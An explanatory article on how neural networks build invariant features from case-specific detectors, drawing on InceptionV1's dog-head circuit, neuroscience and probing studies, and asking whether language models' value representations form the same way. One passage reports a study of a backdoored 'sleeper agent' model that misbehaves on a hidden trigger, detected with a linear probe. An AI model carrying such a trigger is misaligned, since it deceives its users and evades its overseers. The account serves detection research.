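# How neural networks build invariant concepts from context-specific parts, and whether their representations of human values are built the same way

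## Background: features, invariance and equivariance in neural networks

A representation is invariant if it stays the same when the input changes in a way that should not matter. Photographs of a dog before and after it turns its head differ in nearly every pixel, but an image classifier must label both "dog". Some networks do this using parts that are not themselves invariant. One vision network has separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, and a later unit that responds to either.

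Language models, the networks behind chatbots, also have internal states that track more abstract properties, such as whether a statement is true or an act is cruel. Networks might build these representations in the same way, from detectors that each cover one kind of case. If so, a model could reliably detect cruelty in the kinds of situations its training covered but miss it in unfamiliar ones.

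### Neurons, weights and layers

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers (the brightness of each pixel, say) into another (a score for each kind of object). It proceeds in layers. Each layer contains many neurons, and each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the activations in the layer before. It multiplies every incoming activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

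activation = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, weights of 2 and −1, and b = 0. The first input excites the neuron and the second inhibits it. Inputs of 0.5 and 0.2 give an activation of 0.8. Inputs of 0.2 and 0.9 give −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time to reduce the network's errors on a large set of examples. The inside of a network needs studying because nobody chooses these weights by hand. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

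Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to the numbers in that list. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a small network of the kind just described transforms the information at each token separately. The list at any depth is therefore the starting list plus everything the layers so far have added, so a late layer can still use what an early one added.

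### Features, directions and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, in the simplest case with a single neuron. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that each respond to curves at a particular orientation. The neurons fired when shown artificial curves. When the researchers rotated real images, one neuron stopped firing as another, tuned to a neighbouring orientation, started. They also rebuilt the detector by setting weights by hand, and the rebuilt version behaved much like the original.

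Other neurons respond to things that have nothing obvious in common. One in the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore look for features along directions as well as in single neurons. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. If a layer has just two neurons, with activations of 3 and 1, then the activation along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. The first neuron by itself is the direction (1, 0). A layer of n neurons has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n, and real layers have thousands of neurons. The superposition hypothesis is that a network can therefore store more features than it has neurons, with some interference between them. This would explain the neuron that responds to both cats and cars, although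 Barez and colleagues note that such neurons can also arise without superposition.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent every feature as a direction, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. The strong version looks false, because two language models represent the days of the week in a circle. Many examples support the weak version, but it is so loose that hardly anything could refute it.

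An example from the same survey shows how much results depend on which feature the researcher looks for. A small transformer had learned to play the board game Othello. Simple classifiers trained to predict from its activations whether a square held a black or a white stone reached 62 to 75% accuracy. When the classifiers instead predicted whether the stone was "mine" or "yours", accuracy rose to 99%. The activations had contained the information all along, but in terms the experimenters had not thought of. Anyone who looks for moral concepts inside a network faces the same difficulty, and it is probably worse there.

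A circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them that together carry out an identifiable computation. In InceptionV1, for instance, earlier curve detectors excite mature curve detectors of similar orientation and inhibit those of the opposite orientation.

### Invariance and equivariance

Let x be an input, g a transformation such as a rotation, and f the network or some part of it. Then f is invariant to g if

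f(gx) = f(x),

so that transforming the input makes no difference to the output. It is equivariant if

f(gx) = g f(x),

so that transforming the input changes the output in a matching, predictable way. The g on the right acts on outputs, and it can be quite a different operation from the g on the left.

Four edge detectors are enough to show both invariance and equivariance. Suppose each responds most strongly to edges at a different angle (0, 45, 90 or 135 degrees), weakly to edges 45 degrees from that angle, and not at all to edges perpendicular to it.

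| Input | 0° detector | 45° detector | 90° detector | 135° detector | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge at 45° | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Same image, turned by 45° | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Rotating the image by 45 degrees moves every activation one place to the right, and the last one wraps round to the first because an edge at 180 degrees has the same orientation as an edge at 0. In the equation, g rotates the image on the left side and shifts the list of four activations on the right. The list is therefore equivariant, while its maximum is invariant because it stays at 0.9. Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which g leaves the output unchanged (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022, *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*).

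In both this example and real networks, the invariance covers only the cases that some detector covers. An edge turned 20 degrees falls between two detectors, so the maximum will probably dip. If the 90-degree detector were missing, the maximum would drop from 0.9 to 0.2 for upright edges.

Curve detectors in InceptionV1 are a natural counterpart of the toy example. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes ten that are rotated copies of one another and approximately satisfy the equation above. The network learned these copies during training. Some other families of transformed detectors in the network have "holes", where an expected copy is missing.

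Rotations have a simple mathematical structure because they can be combined and undone. Rewording a sentence or moving an argument from a courtroom to a kitchen has no such structure, and Kvinge and colleagues say that their measures do not cover even a change of background in a photograph. For changes like these, invariance means more loosely that the output stays the same across a chosen set of variations. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) gives the example of a signal for an apple's ripeness, which is invariant to colour if it indicates ripeness whatever the apple's colour. Someone has to choose which variations should not matter. That choice is easy for the concept of a dog, but for moral concepts it is partly a moral judgement. Two descriptions of the same act may differ only in a phrase about consent, and a representation that ignored the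 phrase would be too invariant.

### Why invariance needs selectivity

A unit that fires at every input is perfectly invariant and tells the rest of the network nothing. A useful concept must also be selective: it has to respond to its own object and stay quiet otherwise. Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, built this requirement into a score,

S = L / G,

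where G is the share of random inputs that make the unit fire, and L is the share of slightly transformed versions of its favourite inputs that still do. A unit that always fires has L = 1 and G = 1, and scores 1. A unit that fires at one random input in a hundred, but at 80% of the transformed favourites, scores 80. Goodfellow and colleagues set firing thresholds so that G came to about 1%, and they used neighbouring frames of natural video as the transformed versions. Their best single-layer network averaged 32.41, which means that a typical unit kept firing on roughly a third of the neighbouring frames.

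When Kvinge and colleagues rotated images in steps of 45 degrees, the final predictions of untrained networks, which have random weights, changed far less than those of trained networks. This is probably because untrained networks are insensitive to their input in general, not just to rotation.

*On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning* (2015) defines selectivity more strictly. A representation is selective if two inputs share it only when one is a transformation of the other. The maximum over the four edge detectors does not meet this definition. A corner with one edge at 0 degrees and another at 90 can also produce a maximum of 0.9, and no rotation turns a corner into a single edge.

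### Probes and steering

To find out whether a network encodes a concept, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's activations as input. They collect activations for, say, true and false statements, and fit weights that separate the two groups. The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of activations.

A common measure of a probe's success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the probe usually scores negative examples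 above positive ones, which can happen when a direction learned on one subject is applied to another.

Probes can work very well. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave whenever a hidden trigger appeared in its instructions. The experimenters averaged the model's activations over prompts in which the answer to a question about doing something dangerous was yes, and again over prompts in which it was no. The difference between the two averages gave a direction that identified triggered cases with an AUROC above 99%, even though the prompts used to compute it contained no triggers.

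Still, a successful probe shows only that information is present. The rest of the network may never use it, or the probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies the concept. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates whether an internal state carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a format that later stages can use, and whether those stages do use it. For example, the signals leaving the retina carry information about which object a person is looking at, but in a form that needs much more processing. A linear probe tests whether information is present in an accessible format, but not whether the network uses it.

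Steering tests use. The experimenter adds a direction v to the activations h while the model runs,

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength, and watches the behaviour. One way to get v is to subtract the average activation on prompts that a model answers from the average on prompts that it refuses. Adding the result tends to make the model refuse more. The experimenter can also remove a direction, by subtracting from h whatever component lies along it. If behaviour changes, the direction had some causal influence. If nothing changes the result is hard to read, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Nor does successful steering prove that the direction is the whole of the concept, or that it will work in other settings. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) warns that directions can drift from one layer or language to another.

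### Unfamiliar inputs and post-training

Test examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, so a high score on them is little evidence of performance on anything new. An input is out of distribution when it is unlike the training data. A test on such inputs is informative only if we know how they differ from the training data, since a probe might still work when the subject changes but fail when the wording does. The test also needs a check on selectivity, because Kvinge and colleagues caution that apparent invariance on images from a completely different domain may be mere insensitivity.

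It also matters which stage of a language model's training an experiment examines. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text, so it may continue a question with three more questions, as a web page might. Post-training then shapes the model's behavior using examples of good answers, ratings from people or other models, and rewards for completed tasks. A moral concept already present in the base model came from predicting text. If the concept appears only after post-training, then post-training is the likely source, although Barez and colleagues warn that further training can rotate an old direction so that it looks like a new feature.

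### Three things called a "value representation"

The phrase can refer, first, to knowledge of what people call good. Language models have a lot of this knowledge. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two language models write possible actions for each, to express ten basic human values such as security and benevolence. Four models picked, from four options, the action that best fitted a named value. They were right 88.7% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing.

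Predicting what a particular person prefers is a different skill. Suppose someone chooses a cautious, formally worded answer over a bold, chatty one. They may care about caution or just like formal prose, and the two explanations predict different choices next time. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models generalise a person's deeper values or their shallow preferences.

A third sense of a model's values is its own tendencies to act. In one experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), models were told to send money to various recipients with a tool that always returned an error. All the models tried harder for some recipients than for others, and their persistence correlated with how much they said they liked a donation to each. The term "value representation" fits the first two senses better, since they concern what a network encodes, which need not govern what it does.

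There is some evidence of such a gap. Huang and colleagues also gave ten models a standard values questionnaire and compared the answers with the models' free choices among the actions. The correlation was 0.32, compared with 0.41 for human participants. Each comparison uses only ten values, so the figure is rough, and picking an option from a list is a limited test of how a model acts. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) uses a more natural design, comparing the values a model says it would encourage with those its written advice expresses.

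Asking a model about its own tendencies does not avoid the problem. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a model's statements about itself predicted its behaviour less well (a score of 0.24) than other models' statements about themselves did (0.35). The statements were fairly accurate about how AI systems behave in general but revealed almost nothing about how each model differed from the others.

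## How a vision network combines left-facing and right-facing detectors into one

InceptionV1 is a 2014 image classifier with separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. It was trained on ImageNet, about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, roughly a hundred of which are kinds of dog. Many of its neurons respond to dogs. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues traced how some of these neurons combine into a unit that responds to a dog's head whichever way it faces. The network detects each case separately and a later unit responds to any of them, a pattern they called "unioning over cases."

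### The dog-head circuit

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same weights at every position in an image. Each neuron is in effect a grid of identical copies, one for each patch of the image. The weights between an earlier neuron and a later one also form a small grid, often 5 × 5, with one entry for each relative position. A positive entry at the left edge means the later neuron becomes more active when the earlier one fires a little to its left.

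The circuit spans four layers. In three of them, it has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The weights match the layout of a real dog. For instance, some units respond to a head with a neck attached, and the head excites them only if it is on the correct side of the neck.

At every stage, each pathway also inhibits the other through negative weights from its units to the opposite-facing units in the next layer. If an image activates one pathway slightly more than the other at the first stage, the difference is therefore larger by the third.

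In the last layer, both pathways excite the same units. This step still preserves some spatial structure. Excitation from left-facing and right-facing heads extends in opposite directions from the unit's centre, so the snout ends up at about the same point for both orientations.

Two kinds of evidence suggest that the final units respond to dog heads facing either left or right. The photographs that activate them contain dog heads in both poses. The researchers also used feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts an image step by step until a neuron fires as strongly as possible. This produced a dog with impossible geometry, as expected if several poses excite the same neuron.

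Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced this arrangement, because a much cruder one was possible. A unit could add up the evidence for eyes, fur and a snout wherever they appeared. It would then respond to heads facing either way, but also to a jumble of dog parts that didn't form a head.

Olah and colleagues add in a footnote that the detectors for eyes, fur and other features also influence the later head units by routes that bypass the left and right pathways. They do not report how much each route contributes to the response. So the circuit shows that the network contains a union over cases, but not that the head units depend on it for their invariance. One could test this by deleting the left-facing pathway and checking whether the head units stop responding to left-facing heads. Olah and colleagues planned to edit the weights in this way, but *Zoom In* contains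 no such experiment.

### A worked example

A toy version shows what the mutual inhibition achieves. Let L and R be the raw scores for a left-facing and a right-facing head. Each inhibits the other:

l = max(0, L − R) and r = max(0, R − L).

The invariant unit adds the results and subtracts a threshold of 0.3:

u = max(0, l + r − 0.3).

The last column of the table gives the output of a cruder unit, max(0, L + R − 0.3), which adds the raw scores without inhibition.

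| Input | L | R | l | r | Invariant unit u | Without inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-facing head | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Right-facing head | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Jumble of parts | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Upside-down head | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cruder unit gives 0.9 for both a head and a jumble. The unit with inhibition separates them because l + r equals the size of the difference between L and R, so it responds when one direction is clearly stronger than the other. This is why Olah and colleagues say that the real circuit behaves somewhat like an XOR, a logical operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

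The inhibition would make the toy unit miss a dog that looks straight at the camera and scores, say, 0.7 on both L and R. The real network presumably handles such dogs through other detectors or the more direct routes, since ImageNet has many pictures of them.

The unit gives 0 for the jumble because inhibition cancels two fairly strong scores, and 0 for the upside-down head because it hardly excites either detector. Lowering the threshold would not make the unit respond to the upside-down head, because L and R are equal. Only a third detector would, and training produces one only if it reduces errors on the training photographs.

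### The same pattern in earlier layers

Most neurons in the first layer of InceptionV1 detect either a contrast between two colours or an edge. The edge detectors are Gabor filters, each of which responds to edges at a particular angle and position. They nearly always come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other, so one responds to light-to-dark edges and the other to dark-to-light edges.

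The second layer contains "complex Gabor" units, which respond to an edge at a given angle regardless of which side is bright. Both members of a pair excite them. If one filter computes g from the pixels, its partner computes −g, and after each passes through a ReLU the sum is

max(0, g) + max(0, −g) = |g|.

An edge with g = 0.7 gives 0.7 + 0, and the same edge with light and dark swapped gives 0 + 0.7. This is the same calculation as in the toy dog-head circuit, with g in place of L − R. Complex Gabors also receive excitation from several filters at similar angles, and they still respond when the edge shifts slightly.

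Line detectors a few layers later do something similar with colour. In their article on naturally occurring equivariance, Olah and colleagues describe a horizontal line detector that is excited by colour contrasts across the line, whatever the two colours are, and inhibited by contrasts in the perpendicular direction. The unit combines different hues but still detects lines in only one orientation.

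Two further examples from the same article also turn equivariant features into an invariant one, though neither is quite a union over cases. In the first, contrast detectors respond to green on one side and purple on the other, each at a different angle. Together they excite a "centre-surround" unit that responds to a green spot on purple, or the reverse. In the second, curve detectors at all orientations excite a circle detector, which is invariant to rotation because a rotated circle looks the same. The circle detector responds best when curves of every orientation are present at once, each in its proper place around the centre, and only moderately to a single curve, whereas one case alone is enough for the dog-head unit.

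### Why the weights rotate or flip

In all these circuits, the weights have the same symmetry as the features. Each curve detector connects to the circle unit through a grid of weights that is a rotated copy of the next detector's grid. The grids for left-facing and right-facing dog heads are mirror images of each other. A little algebra shows why this symmetry produces invariance, and why the same weights can also do the opposite.

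Take the opposite job first. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine texture on one side and blur on the other, which often marks the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background. They come in rotated copies, but the texture signals that feed them are mostly invariant to rotation. Let a be the grid of activations of one such signal, p a grid of weights, and Rp the same grid of weights turned by 90 degrees. Suppose there are four detectors, numbered 0 to 3, and detector i uses the weights p turned i times:

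oᵢ = Rⁱp · a,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Turning the image turns a into Ra. Turning both grids in a product leaves the product unchanged, so the new value of detector i is

Rⁱp · Ra = Rⁱ⁻¹p · a,

which is the old value of detector i − 1. The four values have each moved along by one place, so the detectors are equivariant.

Now run the process in reverse. There are four rotated detectors with activation grids a₀ to a₃, and a single later unit that adds up

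u = p · a₀ + Rp · a₁ + R²p · a₂ + R³p · a₃.

When the image turns, detector i has the activations that detector i − 1 had before, turned by 90 degrees. The term Rⁱp · aᵢ becomes Rⁱp · Raᵢ₋₁, which equals Rⁱ⁻¹p · aᵢ₋₁, one of the original four terms. The sum contains the same numbers in a different order, so u does not change.

Both steps use the weights p, Rp, R²p and R³p. The weights that make equivariant features run from one input to four outputs and form a column of the weight matrix, while those that make an invariant feature run from four inputs to one output and form a row. One arrangement is the transpose of the other, meaning that rows and columns are exchanged. Olah and colleagues found this relationship when they compared the weights into the high-low frequency detectors with the weights from the colour-contrast detectors to the centre-surround units. Dog heads involve two grids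 of weights instead of four, p and its mirror image.

Real families of features follow the algebra only approximately, and less closely as the features become more abstract. Rotated copies are common in the early layers but give way to mirrored pairs, such as left-facing and right-facing snouts, in the middle layers. Olah and colleagues also found short-snouted and long-snouted versions of the same dog-head feature, and human and dog versions of another. They count these as essentially the same phenomenon, but no operation on an image turns a person into a dog the way a rotation turns one curve into another. The proof above does not apply to these looser families, so the invariance of a later unit depends on which versions training happened to produce and connect.

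### Missing copies, and what sparse autoencoders found

Some families are missing copies, and Olah and colleagues warn that the connections of copies within a family may also differ slightly, so anyone who assumes perfect symmetry may misjudge what the network does. Even the well-studied curve detectors appeared to leave two wide gaps and some smaller ones between their ten preferred orientations. "Double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two very different orientations, partly filled these gaps.

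The gaps turned out to lie partly in the method of counting. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the activations x of a layer as a sum of a few directions:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Each dᵢ is a direction, and fᵢ(x) measures how strongly the feature is present. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but penalises large values of fᵢ, so most of them are zero for any given input. The dictionary can contain many more directions than there are neurons, eight times as many for the layer with the curve detectors. This lets the method find features that the network spreads over several neurons.

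Some of the features Gorton found matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to curves at orientations that had seemed to be missing. One double-curve neuron split into a detector for each of its two orientations, plus a leftover feature that responded to both. Gorton suspected the leftover feature was an error of the method. When she raised the penalty, it shrank and the two single-curve features grew.

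So the lack of a neuron for a particular case is weak evidence that the network doesn't represent that case. Gorton calls her work a very early report, and it gives examples rather than a systematic count. InceptionV1 also divides each layer into parallel branches, and her main autoencoders covered only one of them. When she trained an autoencoder on a whole layer, many features were spread across branches, and even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its weight in the branch she had studied. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), a later study of these branches, concludes that the network as a whole still needs explaining.

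*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) argues that the individual curve neurons and sparse-autoencoder features are slices of one continuous structure rather than separate detectors. Its method uses blocks of several directions as basic units, instead of single directions. One block stayed active for curves at every orientation, and its activations traced a closed loop as an artificial curve turned through a full circle. Three components accounted for 89% of the variation along this loop. The largest repeats every 360 degrees, the next every 180 and the third every 120. In the paper's account, a sparse autoencoder finds many curve features because it can use only one direction at a time.

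Counting the network's cases is therefore not very useful for a continuous property like orientation, because the count depends partly on the tool. The neurons are still real parts of the network, and the next layer receives their activations through separate weights. Head pose is also continuous, so the left-facing and right-facing dog heads might belong to a similar loop, but the analysis of InceptionV1 in *Structuring Sparsity* covers curves, not heads.

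### Simple cells, complex cells and face patches

Neuroscientists proposed the same arrangement for the brain long before anyone found it in an artificial network. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, recorded from 303 cells in anaesthetised cats while showing them patterns of light. They classed 233 as simple cells, which responded to a line or edge at one angle and in one place. Turning the line by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly. The other 70 were complex cells. Many of these also responded best to a line at one angle, but the line could be anywhere within a wider area.

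Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell receives input from many simple cells that have the same preferred angle but slightly different positions. An edge at that angle anywhere in the area they cover excites some of the simple cells, which in turn excite the complex cell. Hubel and Wiesel remarked that the complex cell is in a sense less selective than the simple cells that feed it. They inferred this wiring from the cells' responses and from how cells with the same preferred angle lie together in columns, and they warned readers not to take their diagram of it literally.

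HMAX, a computer model of object recognition from 1999, builds on this idea. Some of its layers combine features into more complex ones. Others take the maximum over detectors for the same feature at different positions and sizes. Taking the maximum also distinguishes the left-facing head from the jumble of dog parts. The head's scores are 1 and 0.2, so its maximum is 1, while the jumble's scores are both 0.6, so its maximum is 0.6. A threshold between 0.6 and 1 would separate them. Adding the scores would not, because both totals are 1.2.

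Recognising an object is harder after a change of viewpoint than after a change of position. Riesenhuber and Poggio point out in *Neural mechanisms of object recognition* that the frontal view of an unfamiliar face does not contain enough information to predict its profile. A system can compute what a shifted face will look like, but it generally needs several views of an object to recognise it after it rotates in depth. This is a reason to have separate detectors for separate views, at least until the system has learned how objects of that kind look from different sides.

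The face-processing regions of the macaque brain seem to go through such a sequence. In *Functional Compartmentalization and Viewpoint Generalization Within the Macaque Face-Processing System*, Freiwald and Tsao (2010) showed two monkeys pictures of 25 people, each in eight head orientations, and recorded from cells in several "face patches". Cells in the middle patches responded to particular views. A cell that preferred profiles responded to the left or the right profile but not both.

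Further forward, in the anterior lateral patch, 92 of 215 cells responded at least twice as strongly to a profile as to a frontal face. These cells responded almost equally to both profiles, with the weaker response averaging 92% of the stronger one. The researchers tested 57 cells on a finer range of head positions, and the responses of 43 peaked at two mirror-image positions. In the anterior medial patch, many cells responded to particular people from almost any angle except the back of the head.

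Response times support the idea that the patches form a sequence. Cells in the middle patches responded after 88 milliseconds on average, those in the anterior lateral patch after 104, and those in the anterior medial patch after 124. Freiwald and Tsao proposed a model in which view-specific cells excite mirror-symmetric cells, which in turn excite view-invariant ones, with inhibition between cells that prefer different views. They did not observe these connections. The model resembles the dog-head circuit, except that the inhibition runs between profile and frontal views instead of between left and right. The responses also kept changing over time in a way that a single forward pass does not explain, so feedback within or between patches probably contributes.

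Evidence from humans is less clear. According to *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses*, one study found mirror-symmetric responses in one human face region but not another, and other researchers have suggested that simple image properties could explain such findings.

### Mirror symmetry in trained networks

Researchers can change how an artificial network is trained and see whether mirror symmetry still appears. Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, showed nine views of each of 225 three-dimensional objects to AlexNet, an older classifier also trained on ImageNet. For each object, they measured how much a layer's activations differed between every pair of views. They then scored how closely the pattern of differences stayed the same when they swapped the left and right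 views, with 1 meaning that it did not change. For faces, chairs, aeroplanes, tools and animals, the score was below 0.1 in the convolutional layers and above 0.6 from the first fully connected layer onwards. In a fully connected layer, each neuron receives input from every position in the image.

Their explanation uses equivariance, but of a different kind from that of the dog-head pathways. In the last convolutional layer, flipping the image roughly flips each neuron's map of activations from left to right. The activity stays in the same neurons and changes position. If the next layer then adds up each map without regard to position, the flip no longer matters. With f for the convolutional layers, g for the flip and h for the sum over positions,

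h(f(gx)) = h(g f(x)) = h(f(x)).

To check this, Farzmahdi and colleagues replaced the fully connected layer with an average over positions, and mirror symmetry stayed at a very similar level.

The researchers next trained four small networks of the same design. The first learned to recognise animals and vehicles, and it treated mirrored views of faces alike even though faces were not among its categories. The second learned to read house numbers, most of which look different in a mirror, and showed very little of this symmetry. The other two were trained on the digit images with half of them flipped. The symmetry for faces appeared in the network that had to label a mirrored 7 as a 7, but not in the one that had to treat mirrored digits as ten new categories. Since both were trained on the same images, the difference came from whether the labels required the network to ignore the flip.

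Farzmahdi and colleagues kept only the quarter of each object's pixels that mattered most to the mirror-symmetric units and shuffled the pieces that remained. The mirror symmetry largely survived. AlexNet therefore responds similarly to mirrored views mostly because they contain similar parts, and the arrangement of the parts matters little. Olah and colleagues report in *Zoom In* that they had expected something close to this jumble of parts in InceptionV1 but did not find it.

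The two findings are compatible because they concern different networks, and because the parts may themselves combine left-facing and right-facing detectors. Farzmahdi and colleagues give the example of a map that highlights noses in profile whichever way they point, and a network could build that map from left-nose and right-nose detectors one layer earlier. But a unit that responds equally to left-facing and right-facing heads need not get its input from detectors for whole heads. Researchers have to trace a unit's weights to find out whether it does, and they have not done this for most invariant units.

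### How far one network from 2014 generalises

Olah and colleagues call their evidence on this point anecdotal. They found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in three image classifiers: AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network. They also saw a few such low-level features in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. They report at least some transformed copies in every network they examined that was trained on natural images.

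They also tested a prediction by building a network in which half of the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to be invariant to rotation. It classified images very badly, but it developed recognisable counterparts of InceptionV1's detectors for curves, object boundaries and partings in fur. This suggests that such families reflect something about photographs rather than an accident of one training run. The experiment cannot show that networks usually learn the rotated copies on their own, because the design imposed them.

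All of this concerns fairly simple features. The evidence for the dog-head circuit comes from a single network with an unusually large number of dog categories. Left-facing and right-facing dogs are presumably about equally common in photographs, so the network saw plenty of both in training. The circuit shows that ordinary training can produce a union over cases for a complex object, but not how often this happens or whether it happens when one of the cases is rare.

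Farzmahdi and colleagues found that mirror symmetry peaked in the late pooling or fully connected layers of every convolutional network they tested, but they did not find this pattern in a vision transformer, which uses the same basic design as today's language models. This is not surprising, since their explanation relies on convolution followed by a sum over positions. The finding does not rule out unions over cases in transformers, but we cannot assume the convolutional results apply to them.

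## Different ways to be invariant, and how to tell them apart

The dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 is one way to recognise a dog whichever way it faces. At least five designs, with quite different mechanisms, would give the same answers on ordinary dog photographs, and their answers would differ only on inputs that the training photographs did not cover.

### Five designs

One design is the union over cases, with a separate detector for each pose.

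A bag of parts, like the cruder unit in the toy dog-head example, adds up the evidence for parts such as eyes and fur, regardless of how those parts are arranged.

A network can also represent identity and pose as separate variables. Given a photograph of a dog tilted by 10 degrees, it computes the pair (dog, 10°). If the dog tilts another 20 degrees, the pair becomes (dog, 30°). The first variable is invariant and the second is equivariant, so later layers can still use the pose.

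A system can also transform the input to a standard pose before passing it to an ordinary classifier. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*. It generates several versions of an image and keeps the one that two large image models, CLIP and Stable Diffusion, rate as most typical. They wanted to fix the mistakes existing models make on unusual views. These mistakes probably arise because people tend to photograph things upright and in good light.

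Finally, designers can build the symmetry into the architecture. The network then has transformed copies of each feature, and a pooling step, such as a maximum or an average, merges them. Ordinary convolutional networks do this approximately for shifts in position, and some specialised ones also do it for rotations.

Real networks can mix these designs. If the detectors in a union happen to be exact copies for every rotation, the union computes the same function as a built-in symmetry, although nothing guaranteed those copies in advance.

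### What each design predicts for an upside-down dog

ImageNet contains very few upside-down dogs, as Kvinge and colleagues point out, so upside-down dogs are a reasonable held-out case. A union over cases with only left-facing and right-facing detectors fails to detect them, as the toy circuit did.

A bag of parts is harder to predict. Turning the photograph upside down moves every part, which makes no difference, but it also turns each part upside down. Suppose four patches of an upright dog show fur, an eye, a nose and an ear, and provide evidence for "dog" of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, an average of 0.75. Upside down, the fur looks the same and the eye looks almost the same, but the nose and ear detectors may fail. The evidence might then be 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, an average of 0.45. The network may still answer "dog", largely because of the fur.

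If the network uses separate variables, whether they work at every angle depends on how it computes them. It might find the line from the eyes to the nose, measure its angle, and describe the other parts relative to that line, which works at any angle. But it could also have fitted the two variables to the tilts that are common in photographs, and then neither is guaranteed to work at 180 degrees.

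In the standard-pose design, the system chooses the transformation t of an image x that minimizes E(t(x)), where E is a score that is low for typical images. If it tries eight rotations in steps of 45 degrees, an upright photograph and its upside-down copy produce the same eight candidates. The system picks the same one both times, so the classifier gives the same answer. Singhal and colleagues warn that this answer need not be correct. If E were lowest for sideways dogs, the system would turn every dog sideways and might misclassify them all. A change of viewpoint is even harder to handle, because a photograph of a dog's back does not show its face.

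A built-in symmetry gives the firmest prediction. Let s be any score for an upright dog, and let the final unit compute

u(x) = max over g of s(gx),

where g runs through the same eight rotations. If r is a half-turn, then u(rx) is the maximum of s(grx). As g runs through the eight rotations, so does gr, and therefore u(rx) = u(x). The network treats the upside-down dog exactly like the upright one even if it has never seen a dog upside down. It also cannot tell a 6 from a 9.

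| Design | Upside-down dog | Dog parts in a jumble |
|---|---|---|
| Union over cases | Fails, unless training produced a detector for it | Little response |
| Bag of parts | Works as far as the parts look the same upside down | Responds as to a dog |
| Separate identity and pose | Works if the rule for pose extends to 180° | Little response, if identity depends on arrangement |
| Standard pose first | Works if the search includes a half-turn and the score favours upright dogs | Depends on the classifier that follows |
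| Built-in symmetry, then pooling | Works as well as for an upright dog, if the symmetry includes a half-turn | Depends on whether the network pools whole heads or separate parts |

### The price of ignoring arrangement

A network that treats an image as a true bag of parts can classify it well. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built BagNet, a network that scores each small patch of an image separately and averages the scores. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels from 224 × 224 images, the correct label was among its top five guesses 87.6% of the time. With 17 × 17 patches, the figure was 80.5%, which matched AlexNet.

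This tolerance of rearrangement is also a weakness. Brendel and Bethge remark that five loose wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle. BagNet often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. This is over-invariance, in which the network treats two inputs as the same even though they differ in a way that matters.

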